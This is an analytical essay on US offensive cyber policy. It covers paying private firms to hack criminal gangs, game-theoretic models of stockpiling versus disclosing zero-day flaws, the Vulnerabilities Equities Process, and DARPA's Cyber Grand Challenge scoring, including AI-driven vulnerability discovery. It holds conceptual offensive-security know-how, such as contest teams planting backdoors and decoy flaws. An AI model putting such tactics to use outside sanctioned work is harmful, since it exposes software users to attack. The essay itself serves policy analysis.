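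A company paid a fee for each approved operation looks for targets that are numerous and easy to approve. It can split one campaign into many small proposals, and use each surveillance operation to justify the next. It neglects the slow work of checking whether a gang has come back. If the fee is paid on completion instead of on approval, the company also has a reason to carry on with a bad operation, because it would lose the fee by abandoning it.

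Paying companies a share of the funds they seize encourages them to target the criminals who hold the most money. The payment is easy to calculate, and the CSIS analysts suggest wallet seizures as a sensible pilot for the programme, although the memorandum never mentions seizing money. But the money a gang holds is a poor guide to the harm it does. According to the White House fact sheet, one in seven young people who suffered sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) as minors reported harming themselves. The gangs responsible may have little worth seizing at any one time.

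A company with permission to watch a gang's wallet could make this worse by waiting for the wallet to fill before acting, since each week of waiting would add victims. The bounty for freeing people from slave ships had the same weakness. No company has yet had the chance to do this. A payer could reduce the temptation by capping the company's share or by paying a smaller share of money stolen after surveillance began.

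The bond would do little to restrain a company on these terms. If officials caught one serious breach in five, a $1 million bond would reduce the average gain from breaking the rules by $200,000. That could deter a company on a modest fixed fee, but the company emptying the wallet in the example stands to make $2 million.

Payment for losses prevented comes closest to the programme's purpose, and it is the only one of the four rates that makes attacking the servers the most profitable job. But it requires an estimate of how much a gang would have stolen if nobody had attacked it. The company would want a high estimate that ignored any fraud that moved to another gang. If there were more approved targets than companies to attack them, officials could get a fairer estimate by choosing at random which gangs to attack first and comparing reported losses from those gangs with losses from gangs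 not yet attacked. This would work only if they could trace losses to particular gangs.

Even with a perfect measure, the programme would be biased towards hacking because it pays for nothing else. A company might prevent more fraud by helping banks block suspicious transfers. The memorandum allows participants to continue other lawful defensive work, but they could not bill the programme for it. A government that wanted companies to choose between attack and protection on their merits would have to pay the same rate for both.

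Of the four, a fixed fee looks safest for now, as long as officials choose the targets. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, favours a tightly controlled process in Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026), in which the government chooses targets using intelligence from companies and its own agencies. This removes the main weakness of a fixed fee, which is that the company decides how hard a target to take on, but it also gives up some of the initiative the programme is meant to bring in.

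### The arguments over hiring hackers

Supporters cite the scale of the crime. The FBI counted about $16 billion in reported losses for 2024, and the White House puts the 2025 figure at more than $20.8 billion, although some of the increase may come from better reporting. The CSIS analysts, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding, argue that government hackers are fully occupied, while some large companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's and are eager to use them. They also hope the programme will open a stagnant market to small firms.

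Lynch replies that the existing methods work. Police forces dismantled the criminal networks Emotet, Hive and LockBit using warrants and help from foreign partners and private experts, and Microsoft shuts down networks of hijacked computers through the civil courts. Lynch would expand these methods and build a larger government force. The takedowns show that private experts were already helping, but reported losses kept growing, so supporters can fairly say that these methods have not been enough.

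The programme's effect on defence depends on how much unused skill there is. If it hires people away from security work, the hospitals and other organisations they used to protect will be less secure. Nobody has measured this effect yet, and it might be almost zero if the programme is limited to a few specialist contractors.

The argument that companies would act faster is weaker, at least under the present rules. Companies can spot a gang's new servers quickly, but every operation needs written approval and a check with other agencies. Shah and Harding warn that sorting criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work, and the opportunity may be gone by then. Officials can speed this up by checking less, and the assumption that a group is independent of any state unless clear intelligence shows otherwise reduces the checking somewhat.

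One of the critics' main worries is that companies will create demand for their own services. In SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War* (December 2025), the security consultant Rafal Rohozinski objected to another bill, H.R. 6309, because private firms could influence which foreign groups the government named as threats and then profit. The objection applies at least as well to the August programme, because companies propose the operations they hope to carry out. The reply is that officials approve each operation and can see the company's other contracts. This should stop many bad proposals, but it does less to identify better targets that no company had a reason to propose. Officials will also often depend on the proposing company for much of what they know about a gang.

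Misattribution is a particular danger in Russia. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and protecting criminals who broke into Yahoo. One of those criminals also hacked for personal profit. Michael Daniel, a White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, told Defense One that it is often impossible to work out a gang's exact relationship with the Russian government.

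Daniel also sees an advantage in this, because Moscow would have to either let the gang take the damage or admit the connection. But the approach works only if the targets are criminals, and Daniel warns of much greater consequences if a company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake. The payment rule matters here too, because a company that earns money from each operation or seizure has no reason to look for evidence that would disqualify its target. Shah and Harding suggest that the government list permitted targets and share the intelligence behind the list.

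Retaliation could fall on people who gained nothing from the programme. Painter warns that companies would make themselves targets, and Shah and Harding report that firms fear for their staff if they have to take on drug cartels. The law firm Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* adds that escalation could reach companies outside the programme. A participating company would not bear those losses, so it has no financial reason to consider them when it proposes an operation. Rohozinski expects foreign governments to ban American technology firms, as Washington banned the Russian security company Kaspersky.

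Alsip replies that America's rivals already use private hackers and now depend on computer networks as much as the United States does, so they also have a lot to lose. That is a fair answer to the claim that the programme would set a new precedent, but a gang could still choose to punish a particular firm or hospital. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after the memorandum. Governments rarely prepare a law that quickly, so the timing is poor evidence that China was reacting to it.

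Rohozinski's gravest warning, written eight months before the memorandum, was that a privateer might hit systems connected with Russia's nuclear forces. The August programme partly addresses this risk by requiring approval for each operation and barring the directors from approving anything that amounts to an armed attack, but a company could still misjudge what a server was connected to.

Coordination is hard even when everyone is honest. A company might destroy a server that American spies were watching. In 2018, the first Trump administration scrapped a system for checking cyber operations across agencies so that military commanders could act more freely. The memorandum brings back a similar check. Daniel knows of no precedent for coordinating officials and companies in close to real time. Starting with a few companies would make coordination easier but delay the gain in scale.

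### Public money for attack and for civilian defence

Rohozinski also accuses Congress of funding attack while cutting defence, saying that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025, provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations and took about $1.2 billion from civilian cybersecurity. Robinson and Forsythe (2025) make the same comparison in *Big Beautiful Bill Includes Funding for Offensive Cyber Operations*.

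The law provides the $1 billion, and the memorandum provides no money. The $1 billion covers four years and is mainly for strengthening the military command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, so it is not a fund for companies that chase scammers. The law also gives US Cyber Command $250 million for work on AI.

The $1.2 billion instead matches a $1.23 billion cut proposed in the president's separate budget request for 2026, which CISO2CISO describes as a drop of about 10% from the 2024 level. Congress partly reversed the cuts, according to an article reposted on longform.social. The request for civilian agencies was almost $12 billion, according to GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets are a Mixed Bag for FY 2026* (2025). The government's later estimate for that year was $12.46 billion.

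Civilian spending therefore rose slightly in 2026, from about $12.29 billion the year before. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports that the administration has asked for $12.23 billion for 2027, a cut of 1.8% from 2026 before inflation. These figures don't support the claim that Congress paid for new attacks by cutting defence. They also can't show the overall balance between offence and defence, because the $1 billion adds to an existing offensive effort whose full cost they don't include.

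The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead civilian agency for this work, faces larger cuts than the totals show. Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025) reported plans to remove nearly 1,000 jobs. For 2027 the administration proposed cutting another $707 million from the agency, leaving it with just over $2 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's Cyber Strategy Has a Budget Problem* (2026). Some other agencies would get more, so the total hardly changes. But much of what they buy protects their own networks, while CISA also helps state and local governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Rohozinski's argument is stronger here, because the proposed cuts fall on defence whose benefits go mostly to others.

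Private companies' incentives to protect their customers have also changed, at little cost to the Treasury. President Biden's 2023 strategy called for compulsory security standards in critical infrastructure and for making software suppliers liable for insecure products. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) finds no new regulation or liability for American companies in the 2026 strategy, which relies more on the private sector to identify and disrupt attacks. A software supplier could therefore be paid to hack criminals who exploit flaws in its products, but the strategy adds no penalty for failing to fix those flaws.

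## Keeping a software flaw for attack or having it repaired

A government agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the supplier, who repairs it for every user, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. This choice remains even when attack and defence have separate budgets.

A zero-day is a flaw that the supplier doesn't know about, so called because the supplier has had no days to fix it. Stockpiling means keeping such a flaw for later attack. An agency that stockpiles risks rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

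In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia (2010) modelled this choice as two games between rival states. At the time, the United States was putting its new Cyber Command under the director of the NSA, so that one organisation would handle both attack and defence.

### The stockpiling game

Two states use the same software, which contains one flaw. State 1 finds it first with probability p and state 2 with probability 1 − p. These probabilities measure the states' relative skill, and both equal 0.5 when the states are evenly matched. If the finder has the flaw repaired, the game ends and both states get 0. If the finder stockpiles it, the other state may find it with its own probability (p or 1 − p) and then faces the same choice. A state that finds the flaw can't tell whether its rival already has it, so it must follow the same rule whether it is first or second.

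A state gains 1 if it alone holds the flaw and loses 1 if only its rival does. If both hold it, the gain and loss cancel. The symbol δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the social cost of leaving the flaw open, such as the money criminals steal through it. Each state bears this cost whenever nobody repairs the flaw. A sole holder therefore gets 1 − δ and its rival gets −1 − δ. If both hold it, each gets −δ.

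State 1's expected payoff is the sum of these results, each weighted by its probability. In the formulas, S means stockpile, D means defend by having the flaw repaired, and state 1's choice is written first.

u₁(S,S) = p²(1 − δ) − (1 − p)²(1 + δ) − 2p(1 − p)δ

u₁(D,S) = −(1 − p)²(1 + δ)

u₁(S,D) = p²(1 − δ)

u₁(D,D) = 0

The p² appears because state 1 must find the flaw first and state 2 must then fail to find it, each with probability p. The payoffs for evenly matched states are as follows.

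| Own choice and rival's choice | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, rival stockpiles | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Repair, rival stockpiles | −0.3 | −0.375 |
| Stockpile, rival repairs | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Repair, rival repairs | 0 | 0 |

When δ is 0.2, each state does better by stockpiling, whatever its rival chooses. Both therefore stockpile and get −0.2, although both would get 0 if they both repaired. A state that repairs while its rival stockpiles gets −0.3 on average, because in a quarter of cases only the rival finds the flaw and the repairing state loses 1.2.

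When δ is 0.5, a state facing a stockpiler does better by repairing, so in equilibrium one state repairs and the other stockpiles. Each would prefer to stockpile while the other repairs, and the game does not determine which one repairs. Moore and colleagues did not let states choose at random. Allowing this adds an equilibrium in which each state stockpiles with probability one half.

The switch comes at δ = 1/3. At p = 0.5, the payoff when both stockpile simplifies to −δ, and the payoff from repairing against a stockpiler is −(1 + δ)/4. These are equal when 4δ = 1 + δ.

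Mutual repair is much harder to sustain. A state whose rival always repairs can expect p²(1 − δ) from stockpiling, which is positive for any δ below 1. At worst, the rival also finds the flaw and has it repaired for both states. Neither state gains by starting to stockpile if δ = 1, because only then does the harm at home cancel the whole advantage.

If the states differ in skill, the weaker one switches from stockpiling to repair at a lower social cost. When its rival stockpiles, a state with skill p also stockpiles as long as the social cost δ is no more than p/(2 − p). A state with a skill of 0.7 tolerates a social cost of up to 0.54, but its rival, with a skill of 0.3, tolerates only 0.18. Moore and colleagues suggest that there might be more repair when one state is clearly superior than when the two are equal. They also concede that a weak state finds few flaws, so its willingness to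 repair them may not matter much.

### The attack game

In the other game, which Moore and colleagues call "cyber hawk", a state that keeps a flaw will use it. If both states hold the flaw, state 1 strikes first with probability q, which measures its readiness to attack compared with its rival's. The first to strike gets 1 and the victim gets −1. The game leaves out δ and puts all the harm on the victim. With A for attack, state 1's payoffs are:

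u₁(A,A) = p² − (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

u₁(D,A) = −(1 − p)²

u₁(A,D) = p²

u₁(D,D) = 0

State 2 gets the same amounts with the signs reversed. If state 2 attacks, state 1 does at least as well by attacking too when p² + 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) is 0 or more. If q is above 0.5, neither term can be negative, so state 1 attacks however unskilled it is. It gains when it alone has the flaw, and it usually strikes first when both have it.

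A more hesitant state may prefer repair. If the two states are equally skilled, q is 0.2 and the other state attacks, state 1 gets −0.3 from attacking and −0.25 from repairing, because it would usually lose the race to use a flaw that both had found. Attacking becomes the better choice once q rises above 0.25. Greater skill can make up for hesitation, and when p exceeds two thirds, state 1 attacks at any value of q.

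Mutual repair is never an equilibrium here. If the rival always repairs what it finds, a flaw that is still open is probably one the rival hasn't found, so planning to attack with it carries no risk. Moore and colleagues use this to explain why the United States resisted a treaty Russia proposed to ban cyber attacks. A state that kept its promise would lower its own q, and a rival that secretly broke the treaty could then attack while the honest state repaired.

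### How often two parties find the same flaw

In these formulas, p determines both who finds the flaw first and whether the other state finds it later. Evenly matched states therefore have a 50% chance of rediscovery, far above the measured rate. Moore and colleagues then treated rediscovery as a separate probability, r. Substituting r into the stockpiling game with p at 0.5 shows that both states stockpile as long as δ is below (1 − r)/(1 + r).

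| Chance of rediscovery, r | Both stockpile while δ is below |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |

A higher r favours repair because a state is less likely to be the only holder of a flaw and more likely to share an open one with its rival, in which case both incur δ for no advantage. A higher r similarly discourages attack in the attack game. Two evenly matched states both attack at r = 0.1, whatever their readiness, but at r = 0.9 a state attacks a rival that is attacking only if its own readiness, q, is above about 0.47.

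The 8% in the first row comes from Andy Ozment, whom Moore and colleagues cite. Ozment examined reports of Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 and found that about 8% had a second, independent report before Microsoft made them public. This method misses anyone who found a flaw and did not report it, including the rival agencies that matter most here. Eric Rescorla had argued that rediscovery was very unlikely because software contains so many bugs.

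Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained data on more than 200 exploits from a private group they called Busby. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris counted duplicate reports of flaws in web browsers, Android and other open-source software, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. The rates probably differ partly because many researchers search popular browsers for bounties, whereas an exploit seller has good reason to prefer obscure flaws.

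At 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else discovers a flaw reaches about one in three after seven years. That would lower the threshold for δ to about 0.5, though an outsider who finds a flaw will often report it rather than keep it for attack.

AI may have made all these figures outdated, because people who give similar models similar instructions may find the same flaws. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion about open-source security, one contributor was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that AI had found. An embargo, during which the finder and supplier keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, would then have little point. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, replied that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), a Linux kernel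 maintainer, reported duplicates arriving within a few days.

In response to Lang, Bagnall (2026) put duplicates at "maybe a third" of valid security bugs at Samba, a file-sharing program. Another contributor had sent about a dozen reports to one large project without hearing of any duplicates, but this is weak evidence that duplicates are rare, since busy maintainers may not reply. None of these impressions is a measured rate, but flaws that turn up twice within days suggest that r is far higher than 8% for the kind of flaw that current tools find easily.

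Other flaws may stay hidden for longer. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated their search and agents that worked on assigned parts found surprisingly few of the same flaws. In *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (Federal News Network, 2026), a writer from the security firm Xint reports that its team reproduced findings by Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. Reproducing a known finding is easier than discovering it independently, and the 12 extra flaws suggest that even a thorough search misses many.

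An agency with an unusual method or a better model may therefore have a low r for its best finds. The advantage may not last, because next year's public models could easily find flaws that today's miss. A stored flaw would then lose value faster than it did when the rate of discovery depended on human researchers.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, writes that governments may have fewer flaws left to use as defenders use AI to find and repair more of them. But governments can search with AI too, and the NSA already uses Mythos for attack, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. If an agency can easily find replacements, it gives up less by reporting any one flaw, but repairing that flaw also protects people less if attackers have many others to choose from.

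### Slow repair

Both games assume that a repair takes effect at once. In practice, the supplier must write and test a patch, and users must then install it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes figures from Verizon on flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

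Suppliers are also struggling to repair flaws. A ProPublica investigation, republished by Techdirt, reports that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in one Microsoft product, SharePoint, in April 2026. The model found flaws in the company's software faster than engineers could patch them. Two months later, the Xint writer estimated that under 1% of Mythos's finds had a complete patch.

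Slow patching can offset a large rise in r. If criminals keep attacking unpatched machines after a flaw is reported, reporting prevents only part of the social cost, and that part replaces δ in the stockpiling game's threshold. If δ is 0.5 and repair prevents all of the harm, at least one of two evenly matched states repairs the flaw once r passes one third. If repair prevents only a quarter of the harm, r has to pass 0.78. Verizon's 26% suggests that repair could prevent only about a quarter of the harm, though it doesn't measure harm prevented, since the most important machines may be patched first.

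Announcing a repair can even help attackers, who compare the old and new code to work out what changed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. According to the group's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers used 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-day use rose from 8 a month to 11, but Google's researchers attribute most of the overall growth to flaws that were already public. One group of attackers took no more than four days after disclosure to exploit a flaw that an AI agent had found.

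These figures partly support keeping flaws secret, but they weaken the assumption that a state must choose between repair and attack. A state can report a flaw and still use it against a rival that is slow to patch, much as Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue after Microsoft had released a fix. The state therefore gives up less by reporting, especially if it patches its own networks faster than its rival does.

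A recent flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how large that difference can be. Che reports in *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* that researchers at a Californian firm found it in August with an OpenAI model and told PHP's developers. Attacks began in late October, before the developers could announce their fix. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or learned of it through a leak. A week after the announcement, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%. If that pattern held for other flaws, public repair would give the United States an advantage missing from the games, in which repair protects both sides equally.

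Faster patching would strengthen the case for reporting. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days. A flaw falls in this group if it is on a publicly exposed system, attackers are already exploiting it, the attack can be automated, and it lets them take control of the system. CISA found that only 1% of the flaws at one large agency needed fixing that quickly and that 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The order doesn't bind private companies, which run much of the software that a stockpiled flaw would leave exposed.

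### More rivals, repeated choices and failed attacks

Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a third state could change their results. If five rivals each had an independent 8% chance of finding a flaw, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of them would find it. That would make secrecy less valuable. But each state would also have more reason to wait for someone else to report the flaw, because one report protects them all.

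*Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, Friedman, Moore and Procaccia's version of the work for policymakers, stresses that the game covers one flaw and is neither repeated nor cumulative. Repetition could make mutual repair possible. With equal skill and δ at 0.2, a state that broke an agreement to repair would gain 0.2 once. If both states then stockpiled, it would lose 0.2 in every later round, so a patient state would keep the agreement. But stockpiles are secret, so neither state could tell when the other had cheated. A growing stockpile should also make the next flaw less valuable, since a tenth way into the same system adds little to the other nine.

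The assumption that attacks always succeed favours stockpiling. If an exploit works only half the time, the advantage of holding it falls by half, but criminals can still use the open flaw and δ stays the same. In the stockpiling game with p at 0.5, this lowers the threshold from one third to one sixth.

The games also leave out theft. The Washington Times (2017) reports that criminals built the malicious software WannaCry using Microsoft flaws leaked from the NSA's collection. It crippled computers in more than 150 countries and briefly disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A theft can expose a whole stockpile, rather than the single flaw that rediscovery usually exposes. Using a flaw is also risky because the victim may copy the exploit.

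Moore and colleagues compared the games with one real case, the computers that control factories and power grids. These computers had such well-known weaknesses that r should be close to 1, so the games predicted restraint, and the researchers knew of few if any reported attacks on them. Stuxnet, which came to light the same year, is an awkward counterexample because it attacked exactly this kind of system, using four zero-days.

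Hausken and Welburn extended the analysis from a single flaw to a whole budget. Each state divides its resources, R, between F units of defence, which cost *a* each, and Z exploits, which cost *b* each, so that R = aF + bZ. It uses z of the exploits and stores the rest. A contest model determines the results. In its simplest form, the defender's chance of protecting an asset equals its share of the two sides' total effort. Each state's payoff is the product of the size of its stockpile, its success in defence and its success in attack, each raised to a power that reflects its importance.

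If the three count equally and all costs and values are 1, each state spends half its budget on exploits it stores, a quarter on exploits it uses and a quarter on defence. The large stockpile results largely from the assumption that stored exploits are valuable in themselves. If one state places no value on storage, it spends about 62% of its budget on exploits and uses them all.

In the model, if the cost of exploits fell by three quarters for both states, each would store four times as many. Each would also raise its spending on defence from a quarter of its budget to a third, yet its chance of protecting its own asset would fall from one half to one third. Hausken and Welburn assume, however, that a state's exploits concern only its rival's weaknesses. Attack and defence therefore compete for money, but storing an exploit leaves nobody at home exposed. This makes the model more useful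 for studying budgets than for deciding whether to report a flaw.

All these models treat a state as one decision-maker that takes its share of the harm into account. A real agency may earn praise and funding for the intelligence it collects and lose nothing when criminals use a flaw it kept to rob the public. It would then behave as if δ were close to 0, however large the true harm. Moore and colleagues suspected that commanders underestimated this harm and suggested public pressure to correct it. Another remedy is to give agencies that bear more of the harm a vote in these decisions.

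### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which several agencies decide together. "Equities" are the interests that each agency represents. *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, by the privacy group EPIC, traces the policy to a working group of 2008 and 2009, which put the secretariat in the part of the NSA responsible for defence. The think tank Third Way describes the process as an internal NSA mechanism from 2010 that gradually became a regular meeting of agencies. In December 2013, a presidential review group advised the government to disclose every flaw unless it had a clear national security need to keep one secret.

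The current rules are in the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), published a few months after WannaCry. They favour disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to the secretariat, which is still at the NSA, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. A board of agencies then tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it can't. The board includes the Treasury and the Department of Commerce as well as the CIA and the Department of Defense. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider within a year.

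The criteria resemble the variables in the games. Officials ask how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely an adversary is to find it, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and ask whether another method would achieve the same result. They also consider the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The rules assign no weights to these criteria, so an official who thinks an adversary is unlikely to find the flaw can still reach almost any conclusion.

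The government has published very little about the results. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies (ODNI), states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had been considered by the board in earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had been patched, because the agencies don't collect this information. They therefore decide whether to report flaws without learning how much protection the reports provide.

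The 10 reconsidered cases suggest that the yearly review has some effect. But the 39 disclosures are hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws the government kept. The law requires the intelligence agencies to tell Congress how many flaws were submitted for review. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress also learns how many flaws the agencies excluded from review through loopholes in the process. Both numbers are classified. No later yearly figure appears to be public.

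Outside estimates suggest that the stockpile was fairly small, at least before AI. The Intercept (2017) reports that the researcher Jason Healey and his students estimated it at between two dozen and 225 zero-day exploits, based partly on how many flaws bounty programmes received each year. Critics had suspected thousands. Even a small stockpile can do great harm, since EternalBlue alone did.

In *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, Willcockson proposes making the weighing of interests more transparent and writing a presumption of disclosure into law. The current presumption is only a policy, which a president can change. A statute reproduced by FindLaw requires intelligence agencies to tell Congress within 30 days of any significant change in how they decide which flaws to submit for review. This makes it harder, though still possible, to change those criteria quietly.

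Defenders of the process can point out that the NSA does not always want to keep the flaws it finds. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Michael Daniel (2026), who helped to run the process while at the White House, recall that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the suppliers. The two nevertheless argue that the process must change because AI will find so many more flaws. Mythos found almost six times as many serious bugs in SharePoint in one month as the government disclosed in a year. A board that discusses flaws one at a time could not keep up with that many. It might need a rule that sends most flaws straight to suppliers and reserves discussion for the few that an agency particularly wants to keep.

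The government has built a separate channel for repair. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes a clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, that collects reports of flaws from government and industry, checks them and passes them on for repair. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* argues that the clearinghouse is unlikely to change much, because there are too few people to fix flaws and it can't compel anyone to fix them.

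Gold Eagle also brings back the conflict of interest that the VEP was meant to manage. It receives other people's reports of unrepaired flaws, and one of the officials in charge of it is the director of the NSA, an agency that attacks foreign networks. The White House has not explained how it will protect this information. Companies have a reason to send their reports elsewhere if they suspect the government might use them for attack before a patch is ready.

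## Prizes and scores in hacking contests, bounties and AI tests

Governments keep most of their decisions about software flaws secret, which makes it hard to connect rewards with behaviour. Hacking contests publish their scoring rules, and some also publish every move. Although the programs used in these contests are artificial, few other settings show so clearly how a change in points alters what skilled people do.

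### An attack-and-defence contest

In an attack-and-defence contest, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed programs. Teams search for the flaws, use them to break into rivals' copies, and repair their own. They must also keep the programs working, since otherwise a team could stop every attack by switching everything off. The organisers choose how many points each activity earns.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest of this kind for machines, the Cyber Grand Challenge. On 4 August 2016, seven automated systems played 96 rounds in Las Vegas without human help. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, puts the prize money at nearly $4 million. First place won $2 million, second $1 million and third $750,000, according to Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*.

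Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. In each round, a team's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured whether the program still did its job without using much more memory or time than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the team's copy and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each rival whose copy the team broke into, up to all six.

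A team with a working, secure copy that broke into one rival's copy would therefore score 233 instead of 200. The victim's score would fall from 200 to 100 if nobody else had attacked it and it had made no successful attacks itself. The attacker would gain only 33 points, but its lead over the victim would grow by 133, and the prizes depended on the lead.

The organisers used a different rule in an earlier qualifying event. They tested each repaired program with their own attacks, and a team that stopped none of them scored zero for that program, even if it had found the flaw. The table compares the two rules. It omits the factor of 100 and assumes that everything a team tries works perfectly and, for the final, that there is a single rival that does nothing.

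| Strategy | Score in the qualifying event | Score in the final | Idle rival's score in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the qualifying event, teams earned no points for attack unless they also defended. In the final, a team lost no points for an open flaw unless a rival exploited it, so defending against a rival that did not attack earned no more than doing nothing. This was realistic, since companies are also unharmed by flaws that nobody attacks, but it weakened the incentive to repair flaws.

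### What the teams did

Repairs also directly lowered a team's score in the final, because a team that replaced a program scored zero for it in that round, and its rivals could inspect the new version. A team that repaired a program nobody had attacked therefore lost 200 points. A team that waited until it was attacked lost 100 points in that round and 200 in the next, while it installed the repair. If the team noticed the attack at once and its repair worked perfectly, repairing in advance gave a better expected score only when the chance of an attack was above two thirds.

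Rivals broke into 20 of the 82 programs (24%). Teams would have lost about 73 points per program on average by waiting, compared with 200 by repairing them all in advance. They couldn't have known this beforehand, but one team replaced all but three of its programs, apparently whether or not anyone had attacked them. Price and colleagues judge that several teams lost points unnecessarily by making such early replacements.

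In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) used the published scores to estimate that a completely idle system would have earned 258,500 points and finished third. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, although it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because data reached it too slowly. The estimate may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs would have worked on an idle system. fuzyll defends the contest's design and attributes the result to the systems' immaturity, since perfect play would have earned 568,800 points. But Price and colleagues suggest that using the organisers' own attacks in the final might have given teams more reason to defend. It would also have lowered the idle system's score.

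Failed attacks carried no penalty. A team could attack each rival's copy of a program up to ten times a round, and a few teams attacked even when they had no working exploit. One of them guessed a secret value at random and was right once. The extra traffic gave defenders more to analyse and could hide real attacks.

After scoring, one team's exploits also left the victim's computer running an endless loop, which could slow its other programs. Price and colleagues did not measure whether this lowered anyone's score. Lazear and Rosen's theory of rank prizes predicts this kind of sabotage.

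The contest also discouraged teams from sharing repairs. Each team could download its rivals' repaired programs and use them as its own, so several teams hid back doors in their programs to punish anyone who copied them. Another team planted a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit but was unreachable on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Outside a contest, defenders have much less reason to mind others adopting their repairs.

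Price and colleagues wanted the limits on memory and processing time to make teams correct the flaw itself rather than wrap the whole program in general-purpose protection, which uses more of both. Many of the programs were so small that any repair would have seemed to add a lot to their memory use or processing time, so the organisers padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams learned to delete the padding and use the space for general-purpose protection.

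The organisers had also kept the exact measurements vague to prevent gaming. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gave teams an approximate method for practice and warned that the contest would measure more precisely. Some teams misjudged the penalties as a result, and most avoided network filters, a permitted form of defence, partly because they feared the penalties.

### A model with many rounds

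In Moore and colleagues' stockpiling games, each state chooses only once. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models a contest over one flaw in which two players choose again every round and an attack may give the victim a copy of the weapon.

A player that knows the flaw can attack, wait, or patch. Patching also reveals the flaw to everyone. A player can discover the flaw on its own, with probability p in each round. It can also catch an exploit used against it and reuse that exploit, with probability q, which Bao and colleagues call a ricochet. Or it can work out the flaw from the other player's patch, which takes a fixed number of rounds. Whatever one player gains from an attack, the other loses. After a patch is released, attacks gain less as the victim installs the patch on more machines.

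The game is hard to solve because neither player knows whether the other has the flaw. Each would have to estimate what the other knows, what the other thinks it knows, and so on without end. Bao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the players know each other's skills, so that both can calculate the same probability, b, that a given player has the flaw. If nobody attacks that player during a round, b becomes

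1 − (1 − b)(1 − p).

If the other player attacks it, b becomes

1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q).

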